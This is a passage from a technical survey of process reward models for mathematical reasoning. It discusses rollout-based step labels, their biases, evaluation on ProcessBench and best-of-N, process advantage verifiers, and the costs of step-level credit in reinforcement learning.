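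Another test shows directly how much success depends on the completing model. Von Recum and colleagues had one model continue disturbed solutions that another had begun. Most continuations were right on 65–67% of problems when the 1.5-billion-parameter model continued, whichever of three models had written the beginning, and on 97–99% when QwQ-32B did.

These rates are probably higher than a developer would see when labelling ordinary solutions. The experiment used only problems that all the models had already solved, and the inserted errors came from a different model, which may make them easier to spot. Some of the inserted errors may not have been errors. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The paper's example of a wrong step states that the new number is 500 plus the original and that it is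 12 less than nine times the original, both of which are true.

Errors that arise naturally give lower figures. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive (2026)* compares how often reasoning models and ordinary instruction-trained models recover from failures in their own solutions. On MATH-500, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, and the ordinary models 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often. If every error were equally likely to be recovered from, eight rollouts would give the hard label 1 to 98% of errors at the 40.8% rate and 79% at the 17.8% rate. Both shares would be lower in practice because some errors are much harder to repair than others.

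Recovery is also much harder from a complete wrong solution than from a single wrong step. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed complete wrong solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model at the start of larger models' reasoning. The larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could continue thinking but often failed to recover. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, yet their accuracy was still only about half of what it was without the wrong solution. Several of these models also appear in the study by von Recum and colleagues, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the contrast. A complete wrong solution already ends in an answer, so it leaves the model less work in which to discover the problem than a single wrong step does.

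For rollout labels, this means that a reasoning model will often recover from the first error and fail only from a later step that depends on it, as in the late placements that Ding and colleagues found. Soft labels are also distorted, because if the completer nearly always notices an error and starts again, the value after the error approaches the completer's success rate from the problem alone. The label then mostly measures how hard the problem is for that completer.

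A step's value can also change without any change in its validity. Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning so far while keeping its content. A judge model checked 100 samples from each of three subjects and found the reworded version equivalent in 92–98% of cases. Rewording still lowered final accuracy more consistently than any other disturbance, including inserted errors. The reworded text contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait, is that right?", and the models continued in the same confident style. Such a prefix would therefore get a lower rollout label because of its tone.

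Limiting the length of rollouts would probably lower recovery rates, because checking and starting again make a rollout longer. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more than in their original solutions, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much. But the limit could also cut off long but correct solutions that continue from valid steps, bringing back false negatives.

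### When values rise along correct steps and fall along wrong ones

If recovery is possible but unlikely, step values should follow a definite order. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove a theorem to this effect. A Q-value is the reinforcement learning term for the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Theirs is the step value on a different scale, so the order is the same. The theorem concerns an ideal policy and rests on two assumptions:

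1. After a correct prefix, the next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong.
2. The right answer is more likely from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

Li and Li conclude that the value rises with each further correct step and falls with each further wrong one. The value of every correct step is above that of the problem with no steps, and the value of every wrong step is far below it.

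The proof compares an earlier step with a later one. Let p be the value of a correct prefix at the later step, and q the value of a wrong prefix there. Suppose the prefix is correct at the earlier step and the policy goes wrong before the later step with probability e. Then:

V(earlier) = (1 − e) × p + e × q

V(earlier) − p = e × (q − p)

If p is greater than q, the difference is negative, so the value rises as correct steps continue. The policy has passed another chance to go wrong. Now suppose the prefix is already wrong at the earlier step, and the policy repairs it before the later step with probability s:

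V(earlier) = s × p + (1 − s) × q

V(earlier) − q = s × (p − q)

This difference is positive, so the value falls with each further wrong step, because the policy has one fewer chance to repair the mistake. If repair were impossible, s would be 0 and the value would stay constant.

The large drop at the first error comes from the first assumption. With e = 0.1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the bare problem has a value of 0.74. A correct first step raises this by 0.06, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.54.

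To check the assumptions, Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They sampled 32 rollouts per step from 256 solutions with more than six steps each. The values of correct steps were generally above 0.5 and rose along the solution. Those of wrong steps were generally below 0.15 and mostly fell. A large model can therefore have a low recovery rate, at least if it doesn't write long, self-correcting solutions. Hard labels would still lose much of this difference, because with eight rollouts and a recovery rate of 0.15, 73% of invalid steps get the label 1.

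The ranking depends on p being greater than q. If the policy recovers so reliably that the two are equal, all the values are the same. If q is greater than p, both trends reverse, so values fall along correct steps and rise along wrong ones. The train ticket problem has this same inequality in a single step, because the false rule leads to the right answer more often than the true calculation does.

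The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, although Li and Li present it as a consequence. A policy that seldom makes mistakes and always repairs them satisfies the first assumption but violates the second. The second assumption also suits a good but imperfect policy better than the ideal policy in the theorem, because a policy that maximises its chance of a right answer would repair every error it had enough room to repair.

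The proof also assigns the same value, p, to every correct prefix at the later step, but real correct prefixes differ in value. In the game of 24, a policy that doesn't undo the valid step 4 + 5 = 9 will fail. The value therefore falls after a correct step, even if the policy never recovers from errors. The theorem holds for such cases only if "correct" also means useful and the policy is equally likely to finish from every useful prefix.

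Ranking the wrong steps against each other was less helpful in practice. When Li and Li trained reward models on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, the models usually chose better solutions if the training ignored the order among wrong steps. Li and Li attribute this to the labels, which mark every step after the first error as wrong, even if a later step repairs the solution.

Li and Li also work out when step value and validity become the same. The policy must almost never go wrong after a correct prefix, and almost never return to a correct path after a wrong one. Training a model to check and revise its work helps with the first condition but makes the second harder to meet.

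## What reward models learn from rollout labels

Once trained, a PRM scores new steps without running rollouts. What it has learned therefore depends on how training turns the labels into scores and how well those scores carry over to other models' solutions.

### From labels to scores

Developers usually build a PRM from a language model that is already good at mathematics. The model's final layer gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, replaced that layer with two small layers that output a single number, and used the number at the last token of each step as the step's score. Xie and colleagues kept the original layer, added a marker after each step, and compared the probabilities of two new tokens that stand for "right" and "wrong". Both kinds of PRM score a step using only the problem and the steps so far.

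Training pushes the score s for a step towards its label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. Both losses are lowest when the score equals the average label of all the prefixes that the model cannot distinguish. A PRM that learned its labels perfectly would therefore output the expected label. For a step with value V and K rollouts, this is V with soft labels and 1 − (1 − V)^K with hard ones.

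With hard labels from eight rollouts, a perfect learner would score any step above 0.5, and so accept it, correct or not, if the completer's chance of success from that step (V) exceeds 0.083, about one in twelve.

A real PRM must estimate V from the text, and on easy problems a visible mistake is one of the best signs that V is low. The PRM may therefore track validity better than the formulas suggest, as the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues did on grade-school arithmetic. More training data, like more rollouts, averages out noise in the labels but not bias.

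To choose between whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one number, usually the product, minimum, mean or last score. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for step values, because each value already accounts for everything that might happen later. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem scores 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and a wrong solution scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The products are 0.28 and 0.32, so the developer would choose the wrong solution, even though its last score is half that of the correct one.

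Another advantage of the last score is that the rollout label for the final step records whether the answer is right, since nothing is left to generate. A PRM trained on rollout labels is therefore also partly trained as an outcome reward model.

### Two tests

*Best-of-N accuracy* measures how well a PRM picks right answers. A policy writes N solutions to each problem, the PRM picks the solution with the highest combined score, and a program checks that solution's final answer. Researchers usually compare the result with the accuracy of a majority vote among the N answers. They also compare it with the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is right, which is the upper limit for any PRM.

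ProcessBench instead measures how well a model finds mistakes. For each solution, the model must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies: E, the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and C, the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. They combine them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

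With this F1, a model that accepts every solution scores 0, because its C is 100% but its E is 0. Xie and colleagues used a different F1 for the labels of their seven completers.

A PRM's answer is the first step that scores below a cut-off. Where a PRM's scores had no natural cut-off, Zheng and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1 on the grade-school problems and kept it for the harder ones. This could handicap a PRM that predicts step values, because correct steps on an olympiad problem may normally have values that would indicate an error on an easy problem.

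Locating an error exactly is difficult, but guessing from a step's position alone sometimes works. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the best such guess finds about 19% of the errors on GSM8K and MATH and 23% on Omni-MATH. The guess has an advantage over a PRM because it applies only to solutions already known to contain an error.

### The same test for three kinds of label

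Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two were the published Math-Shepherd data and PRM800K, which has human labels. For the other two, they collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and ran eight rollouts from every step. They labeled the same 860,000 samples twice, once with hard labels from the rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter model that read and judged the steps.

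In the best-of-8 evaluation, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. The main results score each solution by the product of its step scores, and additional results use only the last step's score.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 (product) | Best-of-8 (last score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
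| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Model judge, same samples | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at locating errors, despite having the least training data, but the PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels scored highest on best-of-8. When the step scores were multiplied together, none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2. When only the last step's score was used, which suits step values better, the PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels did beat majority voting. Rollout PRMs therefore do poorly in best-of-N tests partly because of how researchers combine their scores.

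The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because only the labels differ. PRM800K also differs in its problems and solutions. It covers only MATH, which makes its lead on the olympiad problems more impressive.

The average F1 hides a large difference between easy and hard problems. The next table gives the two accuracies used to compute F1, in percent, for the easiest subset and for OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

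| Source of labels | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4 | 95.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Model judge, same samples | 44.0 | 99.0 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

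On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels had the best F1, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. The formulas predict this for problems where the completer nearly always finishes from a valid step. On OlympiadBench, the same PRM located only one error in eight and rejected most of the correct solutions. A PRM that had learned step value would also reject them, because even a sound start on a very hard problem has a low value. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data instead accepted almost everything. It is unclear why the two PRMs failed differently, since their datasets differ in problems, solutions and completers.

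Zhang and colleagues trained on three million rollout-labelled samples and got an F1 of 40.2, almost the same as with 860,000. Soft labels on the three million samples also gave 40.2. These results suggest that more data no longer helps, although Zhang and colleagues infer from the gap between the two rollout datasets that it still does. A plateau would make sense if the main problem is now bias in the labels rather than noise.

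### How many rollouts should have to succeed?

The team also used the three million samples to test how many of a step's eight rollouts should have to succeed for the step to be labeled correct. The usual hard label requires one success, and they trained further PRMs on labels that required more, up to all eight. F1 stayed at 40.2 when two successes were required, then fell steadily to 29.5 when all eight were, while best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5 to 64.4. They recommend accepting a step after a single success.

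A stricter rule produces more false negatives. If all eight rollouts must succeed, the perfect learner outputs V^8, which exceeds 0.5 only when V exceeds 0.917. From a valid step with a completion rate of 0.9, all eight rollouts succeed 43% of the time, so such a PRM would reject the step. These rejections sharply lower its ProcessBench score, because the PRM fails on a correct solution if it rejects even one step.

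The experiment therefore shows that, with these completers, the stricter rules hurt more by adding false negatives than they helped by removing false positives. It doesn't show that one success is good evidence that a step is valid. Every rule sets a threshold on the same step values, and even the best one left the PRM 16 points behind PRM800K.

### Why the tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues blame the disagreement on solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They randomly sampled solutions with correct answers from the model that generated the best-of-8 candidates and had people check every step. The share with faulty reasoning was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. Best-of-N counts these solutions as successes, so a PRM can lose accuracy by correctly giving them low scores.

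Judging validity should reduce accuracy mainly on problems that the policy rarely solves. If the eight candidates include a sound solution, a perfect judge of validity will choose it and get the answer right. The judge can go wrong only when every candidate with the right answer is flawed, because validity then gives no basis for choosing them over candidates with wrong answers. On Omni-MATH, this would happen 43% of the time if only one candidate had the right answer, but less than 4% of the time if four did and their flaws were independent.

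The team tested each PRM on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data identified the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 22.2% for the one trained on the team's own rollout labels, 26.2% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. These averages weight the four subsets equally, although GSM8K has only seven such solutions. The last three PRMs rank in the reverse order on best-of-8. The Math-Shepherd PRM came last on both tests, so tolerance of flawed solutions is clearly not enough for a good best-of-8 result.

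Another problem with this explanation is that it predicts rollout labels should gain most where flawed solutions with right answers are most common. Of the three best-of-8 benchmarks for which the team measured the flaw rate, OlympiadBench had the highest, yet the PRM trained on human labels scored slightly higher there than the one trained on the team's rollout labels (44.0 against 43.6). More than two-thirds of the one-point gap in the two PRMs' averages comes from Minerva Math alone. Gadetsky and colleagues repeated best-of-8 selection with three random seeds and found that one PRM's score on Minerva Math could have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Flawed solutions can make the two tests disagree, but it is uncertain how much of this reversal they caused.

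The final-answer label probably contributes as well. A PRM trained on rollout labels learns directly which final answers are wrong, and best-of-N tests whether it can pick solutions with correct ones. To see whether PRMs had become answer checkers, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the lowest score in a chosen solution fell on its final step. This happened in 44.5% of cases for the original Math-Shepherd PRM and in over half for two EurusPRM models, which were trained from outcome labels without rollouts. In a solution of five to ten steps, the rate by chance would be 10–20%.

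But rollout labels don't always have this effect. When the team trained its own model on the Math-Shepherd data, the share was 9.8%, compared with 26.8% for the PRM trained on human labels. The starting model and the details of training evidently matter too. ProcessBench scores are a stronger sign of the overlap. When the team applied a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model to each prefix in turn, it scored 38.9, close to the 40.1 of the much smaller PRM trained on the team's rollout labels.

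### Does poor error location matter?

If a PRM is used only to pick right answers, a low F1 may not matter. Ideally, it would rank solutions by the probability that the final answer is right, so a flawed solution with the right answer should rank high. A test that penalizes the PRM for accepting such a solution does not measure how well it picks right answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues found evidence for this view when they compared ten PRMs on eight solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its last step. The PRMs' average accuracies ranged only from 60.0 to 60.8. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scores 31.5 on ProcessBench and the Qwen team's best 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on rollout labels that a model judge had confirmed, scores 73.5, yet their average accuracies were 60.4 and 60.6. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be very useful without locating errors perfectly.

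The narrow range may also mean that the test is insensitive to differences between PRMs. None of the eight answers was right on 31% of the problems, so no PRM could have helped there, and most of the eight were probably right on many others. The PRMs' results might have differed more if right answers had been harder to pick out.

When Xie and colleagues cleaned up their rollout labels in two stages, F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 and then 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy on solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%. Selecting solutions with the PRM trained on uncorrected labels was less accurate than using no PRM, since a single solution, written by taking the most probable token each time, was right 72.7% of the time. However, Xie and colleagues averaged the step scores, which penalises a correct solution for the low values of its early steps. Some of the improvement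 may have come from scores that suited this rule better.

Jia and colleagues retrained several kinds of PRM on one base model and found only a loose connection between F1 and best-of-N accuracy. PRMs trained with the OmegaPRM method had a slightly higher F1 than those trained on ordinary hard labels (30.8 against 27.8), but picked right answers much less often (46.1% against 53.8%, averaged over three policies and up to 64 solutions per problem). Majority voting got 50.2%. But Jia and colleagues' own method had both the highest F1 and the highest best-of-N accuracy.

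The opposing view is right about what best-of-N requires, but PRMs have other uses. Teaching and debugging require knowing where an error is, as does discarding solutions with faulty reasoning. A mathematical proof often has no separate final answer, so the soundness of its steps is the only thing to score.

### Where rollout-trained PRMs stand now

PRMs trained on rollout labels alone have improved little at locating errors. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scores 31.5 on ProcessBench. In 2026, Jia and colleagues got 27.8 by training a newer mathematics model on the same data, and Xie and colleagues got 30.4 with new solutions and a more capable completer. The Qwen team's 40.2 is the highest of these scores. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaced the rollout success rate with a measure of how far a step moves the model towards the known answer,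 and the resulting PRM beat one trained on rollout rewards on every subset. So labels based on progress towards the answer can still train a PRM to locate errors better than rollout labels do.

The leading verifiers now write out an analysis of each step before they judge it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 74.3 and 75.8 for two such models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters respectively. On PRMBench, where the errors were inserted into correct solutions by a language model, the larger model scored 74.6 and the Math-Shepherd PRM 47.0. The new verifiers also start from stronger models, use more computation on each step and read the steps that follow it, so the source of the labels is not the only cause of these gaps. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, had already scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024.

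ProcessBench is becoming dated, because its solutions come from open models of 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours checking its 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or used a result without adequate justification.

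Pandit and colleagues tested how well verifiers find the first error. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 of 37.3, down from 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench. Skywork-PRM-7B, another open PRM, fell from 42.1 to 8.4. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the new test. Weak verifiers failed mainly by marking nearly every step correct, Pandit and colleagues found.

The Math-Shepherd PRM was not among the 29 models in this test, so its score is unknown. Its labelling method would also be hard to extend to these problems, because 78.5% of the samples have open-ended questions, with no short reference answer to compare a rollout against.

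## Training a policy on step values

If a developer trains a policy only to get more answers right, the best next step from any prefix is the one after which the policy is most likely to finish correctly. A validity label doesn't identify that step. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so process rewards should serve final accuracy and need not measure mathematical correctness. The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports this view, because step values appear when one derives how to make a policy more accurate.

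### From outcome reward to step credit

A policy-gradient method estimates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its accuracy, and then moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. Let R be 1 if a solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy's accuracy is the average of R, and the gradient of that average is:

gradient = E[ Σ ∇log π(step | prefix) × R ]

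Here π is the probability the policy gives a step, ∇log π is the direction that makes the step more likely, the sum runs over the steps of one solution, and E is the average over the solutions the policy writes. With this formula, a right answer makes every step of its solution more likely, including any false ones.

Two changes turn this into step credit without altering the average:

1. Replace R with its average over all the ways the policy might continue from the step. That average is the step value, V(prefix with the step).
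2. Subtract V(prefix), the value before the step. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over them is zero, and subtracting the same number for each of them changes nothing.

What remains is the advantage:

gradient = E[ Σ ∇log π(step | prefix) × A(step) ]

Suppose the policy chooses between steps X and Y with equal probability, and finishes correctly 80% of the time after X and 20% of the time after Y. For a parameter that makes X more likely at the expense of Y, ∇log π is 0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. With outcome reward, each sampled solution contributes 0.5, 0 or −0.5 to the gradient, and the average is 0.15. With advantages of 0.3 for X and −0.3 for Y, every solution contributes 0.15. The average gradient is the same, but without the noise from the rest of the solution.

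Adding up the advantages in each solution also shows the equivalence. In the train ticket problem, the true step had an advantage of 0.25 and the false rule had 0.45. If both solutions then reach the right answer, their remaining steps add 0.25 and 0.05, so each totals 0.50. A solution that begins with the true step but ends at the wrong answer, £42, totals 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50. In every case the total is R minus the starting value, so this kind of credit is outcome supervision spread over the steps.

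### What the theory covers

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as process rewards, because maximising their total leads to the same best policy as maximising the outcome reward. They also prove that using plain step values as rewards instead can fail, by constructing a case where the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward.

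If a completer succeeds 90% of the time from the bare problem and after every restatement of it, ten restatements earn 9 points in summed step values, while a correct four-step solution earns at most 4. Setlur and colleagues saw this happen in training, where policies rewarded with a strong completer's step values learned only to rephrase the question. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this, that every choice that maximises the total process reward must also maximise the outcome.

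Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under standard assumptions about how well the data covers the possible situations, learning from final results alone needs no more data than learning from rewards for each step (process supervision), up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They suggest that any advantage of process supervision seen in practice comes from weaknesses in the algorithms.

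Two features of the theorem limit how far it applies to reasoning. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards and that the aim is to maximise that sum, so a false step that leaves the total unchanged doesn't count as a mistake, even if a developer cares about soundness for its own sake. The guarantee also depends on how often each state appears in the data. For a language model the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions share no states after they first differ. When they discuss DPO, a related training method, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder.

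### A valid step with a negative advantage

Subtracting the value before a step from the value after it accounts for how likely the policy already was to succeed, but the value after the step still depends on the policy's ability. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time from some prefix, then writes a valid step from which it succeeds only 10% of the time. The step's advantage is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, so training makes the step less likely.

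This is the right decision for final accuracy, since the policy loses 40 percentage points whenever it takes that route, but it is wrong as a judgement of the step. A stronger policy that could finish the route 90% of the time would give the same step a positive advantage from the same starting value. In general, a step's advantage is the earlier value subtracted from the completion rate if the step is valid, or from the recovery rate if it is invalid, so a low completion rate can't be distinguished from a low recovery rate by the advantage alone.

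A reward model trained on plain values partly learns how hard each question is, and differences do help with this problem. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* compared PRMs trained on plain rollout labels and on labels that add a term for progress. The PRM trained with the progress term scored 49.6 on PRMBench, against 38.8 for the other, but the two were almost equal on another measure of step classification (0.757 and 0.759). The progress labels required 2.4 times as many generated tokens as the plain ones.

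### Process advantage verifiers

Those progress labels follow a recipe from Setlur and colleagues. Since a policy's own advantages add nothing to outcome reward except a larger gradient, they measure progress with a second model, the *prover*. The prover writes rollouts from before and after each step, and the change in its success rate is the process reward. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model trained to predict this change. The policy then trains on an *effective reward* for each step:

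effective reward = Q(step) + α × A_prover(step)

Q, the step value under the policy itself, represents the ordinary outcome reward, and α sets the weight of the prover term.

A separate prover makes a difference here only because each step gets credit for just the change in the prover's success rate at that step. If a step also got credit for all later changes, its total would again be R minus the prover's value before that step, and the average gradient would be the same as with outcome reward, whichever prover was used. Crediting only the immediate change gives the policy information that the outcome does not contain, but this information can mislead. Suppose the policy finishes 60% of the time after step X and 50% after step Y, while the prover finishes 30% of the time after X and 90% after Y. With α = 1, the effective reward favours Y, although the policy does better after X.

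Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary a lot between the steps the policy might write, and falls when the prover and the policy disagree too strongly about which steps are good. The advantages of very strong and very weak provers vary little because these provers, like very strong and very weak completers, succeed about equally often from every step.

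A prover weaker than the policy can still satisfy both conditions. For example, a strong policy might finish 96% of the time after a useful step and 95% after a restatement, while a weaker prover might finish 60% and 40% of the time. In the paper's search experiments with Gemma 2 models, the best prover for the 27-billion-parameter policy was the 9-billion-parameter model. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter policies.

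They also recommend a prover that samples K solutions from the policy and keeps the best. If it picks a correct solution whenever there is one, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V)^K, which is also the probability that K rollouts give a hard label of 1. With K = 4, a step that raises the policy's success rate from 5% to 10% raises the prover's from 19% to 34%, which is a much clearer signal. With K = 32, a step that raises the policy's success rate from 30% to 40% barely changes the prover's, which is above 99.99% either way. In the search experiments with the 2-billion-parameter policy, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

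The formula increases with V, so a best-of-K prover ranks the possible next steps exactly as the policy does and changes only the size of the gaps between them. It would still rank the false rule about percentages above the true calculation. A different model as prover could reverse the order, but its ranking would depend on which steps that model can finish from.

### Progress in search

PAVs can also guide *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each with several possible next steps and retains the best results. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, the best-scoring step from one partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from another raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by value alone keeps the first step and drops the second, because the first started from a more promising partial solution.

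Suppose the first goes from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50, and that the prover's changes are the same as the policy's. The effective rewards are 0.55 − 0.05α and 0.50 + 0.20α, so the search prefers the second when α is above 0.2. The first would still be the better choice if the policy had to finish immediately. Keeping the second for exploration makes sense when the search has several more rounds and would otherwise fill up with variants of one idea.

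On the MATH dataset, beam search with PAVs was over 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than generating complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. That comparison changes both the search method and the score. Setlur and colleagues also compared it with beam search guided by the policy's own step values, which better isolates the effect of the score, and they report an eightfold gain in efficiency.

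In reinforcement learning, PAVs raised accuracy by over 6% compared with outcome reward and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the training samples. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts. These results are from 2024 and come from small models. The efficiency figure compares training iterations, so it leaves out the rollouts Setlur and colleagues needed to train the verifier.

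### Step credit inside the training loop

Another approach runs fresh rollouts during training instead of using a trained verifier. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) modified PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that normally trains a second network to predict values. They found that this network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO replaces it with nine rollouts by the current policy from each step, and uses them only to estimate values.

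Models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters were more accurate on GSM8K and MATH when trained with VinePPO than with PPO or GRPO, a simpler algorithm that samples a group of solutions per problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds and matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. The theory predicts this kind of gain because less noise makes each update more useful without changing the goal. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that rollout estimates are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them. For example, if rollouts had a tighter length limit than solutions, they would give the values of a slightly different policy.

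Later methods aim to get more from each rollout, several by growing a tree of solutions with shared beginnings. One method described in *GraphPO* (2026) uses the share of correct answers below a branch as that branch's value, so the solutions used for training also supply the estimates. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) kept the number of training solutions at eight but estimated values from a tree of fifteen, and pass rates rose on three benchmarks. *CATPO* (2026) adds a stage that detects uninformative trees and repairs them before the update. TreePO, also described in *GraphPO*, prunes low-value paths to save computation, which probably removes some valid but difficult routes before the policy can practise them.

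The most careful study so far of the tokens needed to train on step values had unfavourable results. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at five points, ran rollouts from each cut and gave each segment credit for the change in value. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But with four rollouts per cut, the rollouts took 91% of all generated tokens, so a token budget that allowed 584 updates with ordinary GRPO allowed only 50 with this reward. The table shows the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points, when both methods had the same token budget.

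| Rollouts per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The deficit at equal tokens also appeared in three Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. These models are small and write short solutions, and larger ones might behave differently.

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured VinePPO's time savings against PPO, so the savings don't contradict these results. Their comparison with GRPO may have favoured step credit, because they took GRPO's initial settings from PPO, which usually trains on each batch several times. In small pilot runs by Singh and colleagues, reusing samples in a similar way raised accuracy by 7.7 points with the rollout reward but lowered it by 5.9 points with GRPO.

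Singh and colleagues also found that training can fail even when the step credit pushes the policy in the right direction. In a separate experiment, they gave the step credit a large weight. Its contribution stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They think the policy over-optimised the reward, since it drifted much further from the original model than in runs with a small weight.

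A verifier model that reads the solution could provide detailed rewards without rollouts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) added a verifier's score to the usual correctness reward when training an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, and reports higher accuracy for the same number of training steps. That comparison also leaves out the compute used to produce the reward.

### What repeated training does

The equivalence with outcome reward holds only when the step values come from the current policy. A PRM trained once on rollouts keeps predicting the old policy's values as the policy improves. Suppose the policy learns to finish the difficult route 70% of the time. A frozen PRM would still give the step that starts that route an advantage of −0.40, which would be wrong even as an estimate of the step's effect on final accuracy. Fresh rollouts avoid this, but they add the overhead that Singh and colleagues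 measured.

Changes in the policy during training matter less for a PAV, because its prover was never meant to match the policy. Both provers that Setlur and colleagues used in reinforcement learning became weaker than the policy within a few updates, but the fixed PAVs kept helping. The researchers expected larger gains from updating the prover during training but could not run that experiment, and they leave open how to choose good provers for a policy that keeps changing.

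Even up-to-date values can steer a policy away from a difficult route that it would eventually do well with. Suppose the policy takes that route 20% of the time and succeeds on 10% of those attempts. If its overall success rate from the prefix is 50%, it must succeed 60% of the time on its other routes. The difficult route gets a positive advantage only once the policy can finish it more than 60% of the time, and that threshold rises as the policy improves on the other routes. Each update also makes the difficult route rarer. When the policy takes it 20% of the time, a group of eight solutions has an 83% chance of including it at least once. When the policy takes it 2% of the time, that chance falls to 15%.

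When the policy does take the route, however, the later steps that lead to success get positive advantages, so the policy also gets better at finishing. Whether it improves fast enough depends on how often it still takes the route. Ordinary outcome reward has the same weakness because its average gradient is the same.

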